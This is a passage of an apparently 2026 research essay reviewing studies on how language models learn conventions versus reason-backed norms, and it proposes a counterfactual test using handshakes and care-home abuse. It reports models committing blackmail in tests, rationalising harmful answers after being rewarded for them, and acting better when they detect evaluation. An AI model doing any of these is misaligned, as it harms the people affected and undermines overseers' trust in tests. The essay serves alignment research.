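*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of reasons from that of other details. The researchers had the model Qwen 3.6-27B write its own training tasks from a document of principles and grade its own answers. Its average rate of blackmail and similar misconduct in tests fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. The researchers then changed the document that the model used when writing its answers. A version with only the titles of the principles reduced misconduct less, which they take as evidence that explanations help. But a version that replaced the explanations with more specific rules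 did about as well as the original, so the titles might have done worse because they lacked detail rather than reasons.

Reasons could still help with situations that the specific rules don't cover. A model that knows why it shouldn't blackmail an engineer can work out that it shouldn't threaten the engineer's family. Conventions don't allow this kind of inference. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented "Python 4", a dialect of the Python programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Knowing about the semicolons doesn't help a model guess that "Perhaps" exists.

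Baines and colleagues trained models on documents describing eight arbitrary rules, then on examples of code that used only four of them. After seeing the examples, the models used those four rules more often and the other four less often. It seems that developers should include examples of each arbitrary rule in training or let the model look the rule up when needed.

The team's main experiment used a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. The charter required crews to have enough skill for a job and gave priority to those that had worked least that year. The team trained one model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. A model could have learned from these examples either to follow the charter or to choose the cheapest crew, just as the Boston driver could be following either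 a fixed rule or the traffic. When the charter's choice was later not the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then changed 164 of the examples (2%) so that the cheapest crew won even though the charter required another. A model trained on this set followed the charter only 13% of the time, yet discussed and endorsed it about as readily as the first model did. Describing a principle at length is evidently not enough to make a model follow it if even a few examples reward breaking it.

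### Arguing a rule away

Knowing the reason for a rule can help a model recognise that a reclaimed slur doesn't demean anyone, but it can also help an agent argue that it doesn't need a second engineer's approval.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) looked for this kind of rationalisation in gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model. They trained it on three constitutions containing the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. One constitution gave no reasons, one said only that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four rules from America's interests.

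The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% after 60 rounds of this training. The models with constitutions had reached 60% by then, but they caught up after another 60 rounds. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification.

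The models trained on reasons rationalised about as often as the model trained on bare rules, so stating reasons neither caused nor prevented the rationalising. Khursheed and colleagues summarise earlier work by Li and colleagues, which found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret them. But Li and colleagues did not then reward their models for breaking the rules, and a strong enough reward may override any explanation.

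Khursheed and colleagues also chose poor reasons. In their third constitution, the reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. None of the three constitutions used the obvious reason, that somebody gets hurt. Further training often weakened the models' preference for America, which was supposed to justify the cheese rule, but their cheese preferences mostly survived. They trained only one small model, once on each constitution, so a better-chosen reason might still make a difference.

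Developers can at least avoid rewarding clever excuses. Under the grading instructions in *SIGMA*, a well-argued rationale never made up for failing a criterion. A model graded this way can't raise its score by explaining why two approvals were unnecessary.

### Local rules within fixed limits

The obvious solution is to train a model on both conventions and reasons, so that it learns conventions locally but follows them only within limits justified by reasons.

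*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason from whatever principles they are given. On principles that had not appeared in training, this method did better than standard "constitutional" training, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers. A developer could give such a model the local rules when deploying it in a new place.

A model that learns conventions for itself also has to notice when they change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a mathematical study from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe an assistant that updates its picture of a user's values a little at each step. Their formula is

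new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × what the user values now

where λ is the speed of learning. If we apply this to Sweden's switch in 1967, an assistant with λ = 0.1 would take seven steps to move more than halfway from "left" to "right", and one with λ = 0.01 would take 69. Tomašev and colleagues warn that slow assistants can hold people to outdated values.

A high λ is clearly better for learning which side of the road to drive on. But an assistant that updated all its norms this quickly would soon accept hitting people if it worked in a care home where the staff accepted it. The study distinguishes global values from local ones, but "global" means shared by a whole society, and the assistant learns both kinds at the same speed. In the combined approach, what people around the assistant do should change its conventions quickly but should not weaken its limits at all. A developer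 might still revise the limits after learning something new about what hurts people.

The developer's limits also have to rule actions out altogether, because a penalty can be outweighed. Oldenburg and Tan's agents weigh each norm by multiplying the probability that it is in force by a penalty for breaking it. Suppose a robot in the care home is 90% sure that the local norm is to hit residents who complain, and the penalty for refusing is 10. The expected penalty for refusing is then 9. If the developer adds a penalty of 50 for injuring someone, the robot refuses. But if the staff punish refusal more harshly and their penalty rises to 100, the expected penalty for refusing is 90 and the robot hits the resident. Even with hitting ruled out, the robot should still believe that the staff have this norm, since that helps it predict what they will do and warn someone.

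However, training a model on a ban doesn't guarantee that the model will obey it. In the experiment with trading ships, the model trained without conflicting examples kept following the charter even when the crew it required became much more expensive. When 2% of the training examples conflicted with the charter, the model followed it less and less as the price rose.

The tasks in *SIGMA* suggest how to teach the two kinds of norm together. Zhang and colleagues generated the tasks in pairs that differ in one important fact. In one pair, a research assistant program is allowed to analyse some old data. The project leader lets it keep the data afterwards in one version but not in the other, so the right action differs.

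A developer could write similar pairs for conventions, such as a driving question set first in Boston and then in Singapore. Reason-backed norms need another kind of pair, in which local practice changes but the right action stays the same. For example, drivers might stop for pedestrians in one version and not in the other, and the car should protect the pedestrian in both. *SIGMA* has no pairs of this kind, because its method requires the changed fact to affect what the model should do.

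## Testing how a model treats each kind of norm

A developer who has tried to teach a model both kinds of norm can't tell whether the training worked just by counting how often the model agrees with people about norms. Suppose the model says that visitors to an office in Boston should shake hands, and that staff in a care home there should not hit residents who complain. Both answers are right, but the model could have reached both by recalling what people in Boston approve of. Its answers don't show whether it would give up the rule against hitting as readily as the handshake if local opinion changed.

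More precise measures of agreement have the same limit. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models to estimate how people in 90 societies had rated 150 everyday scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various situations. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. A model that underestimates these differences will often follow the wrong convention. But even perfect estimates would show only that a model can predict approval. If a model correctly predicted that the staff of a care home approve of hitting residents, we still wouldn't know whether it would join in.

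Models can also rate how wrong an act is. According to *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), Grok and Meta models rated violations of social norms at least as severely as people did, while the other models, which were the majority, gave them an average score of about 0, meaning hardly wrong at all. However, severity is a poor guide to whether a norm depends on practice. For example, driving on the left in Boston is seriously wrong, but the norm it breaks is a convention.

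### What ScopeBench measures

*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the distinction because it classifies norms by whom they apply to. It labels 975 norms "universal", such as the ban on torture, and 2,348 "specific", such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. The specific norms come from 49 countries. At least two of three reviewers had to confirm each label.

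In the simplest task, a model reads a norm and labels it universal or specific. Six of the 21 models, all from the Llama and Mistral families, were right at least 97% of the time. GPT-4.1 labelled 70% of the universal norms as specific.

In another task, which is closer to ordinary use, the model reads a statement that gives a norm the wrong scope, for example by presenting a universal protection as one culture's custom, and says whether the statement is accurate. GPT-5.5 wrote the statements and graded the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it accepted the mistake or replaced it with another. Apart from one model that kept refusing the task, the models gave harmful answers between 29% and 51% of the time.

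Success at labelling did not predict success at this task. The six best labellers gave harmful answers 40% to 42% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4.1, and the correlation across all 21 models was 0.09. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that correctly identifies universal norms will answer users accordingly.

Some of the scoring is debatable. Norwegians do reject torture, so a model could accept a statement saying so without believing that torture is acceptable elsewhere. In a third task, the model says whether a norm is specifically tied to a given country's culture, and any "yes" for a country other than the norm's source counts as an error, even though some norms are shared. For example, standing chopsticks upright in rice is bad manners in both China and Japan.

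Even with perfect scoring, the benchmark would measure how widely a norm applies, not why it applies. Drivers almost everywhere stop at red lights, although another colour would have worked as well. A rule against swimming in a river may exist in only one district, but if the river has crocodiles, the reason for the rule doesn't depend on what other people do. None of the tasks changes a practice to see whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

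A benchmark about punishment would not separate the two kinds of norm either, because people punish violations of both. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked people how observers would respond to 450 norm violations. When the observer was a stranger, about 60% of answers were that the stranger would do nothing. Six models predicted sanctions more often than people did. A model with this bias could overestimate how firmly a community enforces its rules, whether they are about table manners or theft.

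### A test that changes the practice

A better test would keep the situation the same and change what people do:

1. Choose a convention, such as greeting people with a handshake, and a reason-backed norm, such as not injuring people.
2. Describe situations in which local people follow the norm, and record how often the model follows it too.
3. Rewrite each situation so that the local practice is different. People in the office now bow to one another, and staff in the care home now hit residents who complain.
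4. Record how often the model still follows the original norm, and subtract this from the earlier figure.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model shakes hands in 95% of the situations where local people do and in 10% of those where they bow. This gap of 85 percentage points is large, as it should be for a convention. Suppose also that, in the care home, the model refuses to hit residents in 96% of the situations where the staff don't hit them, but in only 60% of those where they do. This gap of 36 points is a warning sign. It should be close to zero, because being hit hurts a resident just as much whatever the staff usually do.

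The model would have scored 0.95 and 0.96 on a test that never changed the practice, and the developer would have seen nothing wrong. The next table compares this model with three others that would have had the same scores. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Shakes hands: local people do / they bow | Refuses to hit: staff don't hit / they do |
|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 0.95 / 0.10 | 0.96 / 0.60 |
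| Copies local practice in everything | 0.95 / 0.10 | 0.96 / 0.12 |
| Never adapts | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
| Treats each kind of norm correctly | 0.95 / 0.10 | 0.96 / 0.95 |

Developers need both gaps, because a model that never adapts does as well in the care home as one that treats each norm correctly. Excessive rule-following is a real problem. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users get around rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd, or imposed by someone without the authority to do so.

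The test also needs enough situations. With 100 in each condition, the standard error of the 0.36 gap is √(0.96 × 0.04/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100), or about 0.05, so the true gap probably lies between 0.26 and 0.46. A fall from 0.96 to 0.91 could easily be chance, but if the rule were one against injury, a larger test would be worthwhile.

When a model stops following an old convention, researchers should record what it does instead. Replacing handshakes with bows and no longer greeting people would both lower a model's handshake score, but only the first shows that the model has adapted. For reason-backed norms, researchers should score the result for the person at risk, so that a car that protects pedestrians in an unusual way still counts as complying. A mixed norm, such as a speed limit outside a school, needs two scores, one for following the new limit and one for still slowing down when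 children run into the road.

Parts of this design already exist. Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to convention by imagining a change in a person's memories of what others do. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) tested agents on 15 "counterfactual norms", made by reversing real ones and removing any mention of the culture they came from. For example, "Pay respect to seniors" became "Pay respect to children". Researchers would still have to apply the same kind of change to norms that protect people and compare the results.

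Even a small gap in the care home would not prove that the model refuses because hitting hurts, since it might be following the home's written rules. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) had the same problem, because in its main scenarios the option that followed the norm was almost always the less harmful one too. The researchers therefore wrote separate scenarios in which following the stated rule would hurt somebody, and in those the model OLMo-3 shifted towards following the rule. The care-home test could include a version in which the written rules allow hitting.

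### What could distort the gaps

A model might respond to particular words instead of the situation. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, by Davide Liga and colleagues, describes patterns of activity inside models that seemed to detect moral content, but most of them were responding to the word "morally". They were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for phrases about how people treat one another. If the care-home scenarios contain words like "abuse" and the greeting scenarios contain words like "custom", a model could produce the right gaps from the vocabulary alone. Researchers should use neutral descriptions for both norms and change only the facts about local practice.

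Models' answers also tend to follow the claims in a prompt, even false ones. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tested three open-weight models on 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia gives the host a present, which by local custom the host should put aside to open later. When the prompt named only the country, the models gave advice that fitted local custom in 58% to 75% of scenarios. When it also made a false claim, such as that Indonesians open presents immediately, the share fell to between 16% and 43%. When the researchers blocked the effect of the false claim inside two of the models, performance returned to roughly what it had been without the claim. Those two models still had the relevant knowledge, but the false claim had overridden it.

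A large gap in the care home could therefore mean that the model treats the rule against hitting as a convention, or that it gives in to whatever the prompt says. Either would be dangerous in a real care home. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing two versions, one in which a user only asserts that the staff hit residents and another in which the model sees records of them doing it. A gap that appears only with the user's assertion suggests deference to the user. If it also appears with the records, what the staff do is affecting the model's own conduct.

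Arif and colleagues also trained the models on examples with false claims, which raised their performance under such claims to between 85% and 93%. This training is useful against misinformation, but it could make a model worse at following conventions that really have changed. For example, on the morning Sweden switched to driving on the right, such a model might have kept assuming that Swedes drive on the left.

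A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. This would distort the care-home gap most, since a home where all the staff openly hit residents sounds like something a researcher made up. A model that detected the test could show a gap near zero and still copy the staff in a real home. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) took precautions against this for a benchmark of simulated group chats. They had a model write each setting before telling it which norm the scenario would involve, and instructed it not to mention rules, evaluation or AI. They never told the model under test that it was being tested.

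The same benchmark shows that a model's habits affect how well it follows norms. Jacniacki and Bilski arranged some norms in opposing pairs, so that one group expected people to use first names and another expected titles. The six models complied 99% of the time when the norm was informal address, but only 64% when it was formal. A model that tends to choose handshakes could similarly seem slow to adapt when people start bowing, so researchers should also test a change from bowing to shaking hands.

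Finally, the form of the question affects the score. When Arif and colleagues named the country and offered two options, the models chose the right one 76% to 87% of the time, well above their scores for advice in their own words. Zhu and Lazar (2026) found a similar difference in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* They asked three leading models to list what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should consider. The lists covered 84% to 89% of the points that philosophers had listed, while the models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored 68% to 72%. A developer who wants to know how an agent will behave in a care home should therefore give it tasks there, as well as questions about them.

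### Learning a hidden rule from silence

In the counterfactual test, the model gets information about the local practice. Wynn and colleagues studied whether models can work out a practice for themselves. In their experiment, a group of debating agents shares its reasoning with a newcomer only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden rule.

The community debated each of 50 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. Its two established members ran GPT-5-nano, and the newcomer ran Gemma-3 4B, a small open-weight model. In each run, the members followed a hidden norm from a list of 48. Some norms concerned ordinary writing, such as using exactly three paragraphs or beginning with "Great question!". Others required made-up words, such as "plok" instead of "therefore".

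When the members refused to share their reasoning, they never said what was wrong or that there was a norm. Wynn and colleagues chose this sanction because people also often respond to violations with silence or avoidance. The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more as the run went on.

When the newcomer had only a memory of recent debates, its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Replacing the small model with Claude Sonnet did not solve the problem.

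What helped was a separate component, which the researchers call a normative module, that edited the newcomer's messages before it sent them. They tried four versions:

- One edited each message to resemble the members' messages, without stating a rule.
- Another first wrote down what the rule seemed to be, then edited the message to fit.
- A third kept track of what each member seemed to believe about the rule.
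- The last compared messages that the members had accepted with messages they had refused.

Messages followed the norm 69% of the time on average when Gemma 4 31B ran the module, and about 35% of the time when GPT-5-nano or Qwen3 8B ran it. The version that never stated a rule did best overall, at 61%.

Some of the failures probably came from difficulty with writing, not with learning norms. Success averaged 61% for norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, but 17% for those that required an exact count. It is harder to explain why, with one of the modules, Qwen3 8B began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the rule, but with "zorbax" only 2% of the time when that was the rule. The two rules differ only in a nonsense word, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to grasp the kind of rule.

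### Copying the quirks

The systems that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most of the members' unenforced quirks. Some modules wrote down rules that mixed these quirks with the norm. In one run, where the norm was to include a lightning bolt, the module identified that norm but also concluded that every message needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

The newcomer could in principle have told the difference. If one member used a star and the other didn't, yet they still talked to each other, the star was evidently optional. The newcomer could also have experimented by leaving out one feature at a time. If it had sent a lightning bolt without a star and got a proper answer, it would have learned that the star was optional. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should check whether a message would have gone unanswered without a particular feature.

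Copying everything can still be sensible for someone new to a group, because adding an unnecessary star does almost no harm, while leaving out a necessary one is met with silence. The researchers therefore made copying take up needed space, using the 200-word limit and long quirks such as the sonnet. Both the newcomer and the module were given the limit, so a system that identified the quirks would have dropped them to leave room for the norm and the answer. Instead, with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the module models, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

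Young children also copy pointless actions, which psychologists call over-imitation. A child who watches an adult tap a box before opening it may tap the box too. Many psychologists think children do this because they believe people are supposed to open the box that way. But Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Keupp and others in which preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a material cost.

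This comparison counts against the models, but it is inexact because the children and the models had different tasks. A model may also fail to fit a sonnet, a norm and an answer into 200 words partly because it is bad at planning length. Still, the models had been given the limit, and leaving out the sonnet would have been the easiest way to meet it.

*SCENE* is more encouraging about newer models. In cases where a model broke a group's norm at least once, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to break it less often afterwards if they had already seen more examples of others following it (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). Four open-weight models showed no clear relationship. After a rebuke, Claude apologised, backed down or changed its style 84% of the time, compared with 58% for the weakest model. However, the groups had norms that real people might have, such as answering bad news with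 dark humour, so the models may have recognised them from training. *SCENE* also didn't include quirks, so it doesn't show whether the stronger models can ignore conduct that nobody enforces.

All 48 norms in Wynn and colleagues' experiment were arbitrary, like the silly rules in earlier simulations, so the experiment tests only the skill that conventions require. It doesn't test whether a model would refuse if joining the debate required hurting someone.

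### The same machinery for theft and bad manners

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it processes the two kinds of norm differently. Liga and colleagues asked whether language models use the same internal parts to judge a theft and a rude remark.

They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by only a few words, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Five annotators checked the pairs without knowing which category each belonged to, and 227 passed. In 80 pairs, one phrase was morally better. In 107, one was better by some other standard, such as prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. The remaining 40 described better and worse things, such as a good or bad harvest, and involved no judgment of what anyone did. The team gave the phrases to 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.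 They added "is morally" or just "is" after each phrase and measured whether the model continued with a word like "good" or one like "wrong".

The experiment tested attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Liga and colleagues measured each head's contribution by running the model on the worse phrase with that head's output copied in from the better phrase. If the model's answer became more favourable, the head had helped produce the judgment. They then divided each head's effect by the total for all heads. If copying one head's output moved the answer by 0.02 and the total was 0.40, that head's share would be 5%.

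The researchers had already used a separate set of phrases to pick out the ten heads in each model that seemed most involved in moral answers. These heads did not have a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence or manners, as they should have if they specialised in morality. The moral share divided by the share for other norms averaged 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Disabling the ten heads also weakened both kinds of judgment by similar amounts. With "morally" in the prompt, it removed about 23% of the models' preference for the better phrase in moral pairs and 28% in the others.

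The models could nevertheless tell the categories apart. When the prompt ended with "is a matter of", they ranked the annotators' category as the most likely of the five standards 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But this information had little influence on their verdicts. When Liga and colleagues removed or altered the part of the internal signal associated with moral words in the eight smallest models, moral judgments weakened by 2% to 11% in seven of them, and other judgments weakened less or not at all.

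A model may store moral concepts together even if it uses shared parts to reach its verdicts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that the internal representations of six kinds of moral concern, including harm, fairness and loyalty, had something in common that matched non-moral concepts did not share to the same degree.

Liga and colleagues' categories also don't match the division between conventions and norms backed by reasons. One of their prudential pairs contrasts inspecting a tent before a camping trip with forgetting it, and campers have a reason to inspect a tent whatever other campers do. Only 22 of the pairs concern etiquette, and some of those involve more than convention. For example, a guest who avoids the host may hurt the host's feelings.

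A model could also use the same heads for both kinds of norm and still treat them differently when a practice changed. Those heads could help it judge both a handshake and a blow, while other parts of the model determined whether local custom mattered to the answer. Researchers could test this by running the counterfactual test and tracing how the information about local practice reaches the model's answer in each case. They could also use Arif and colleagues' method of blocking a statement inside the model. If a model that had agreed to hit residents refused again once researchers blocked the statement about the staff, they would know that the statement had overridden its restraint.

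Neither Wynn and colleagues nor Liga and colleagues show how the strongest current models treat the two kinds of norm. The newcomer in the debates had only 4 billion parameters, and the best model that edited its messages had 31 billion. Liga and colleagues tested even smaller models, and had them complete short phrases without the chat format or any written reasoning. Larger models might separate the two kinds of norm more sharply, or just be better at copying. Outsiders can't repeat the work on attention heads with a closed model because it requires access to the model's internals. But anyone who can send the model prompts can measure how it responds when the people in the office start bowing and when the staff in the care home start hitting residents.
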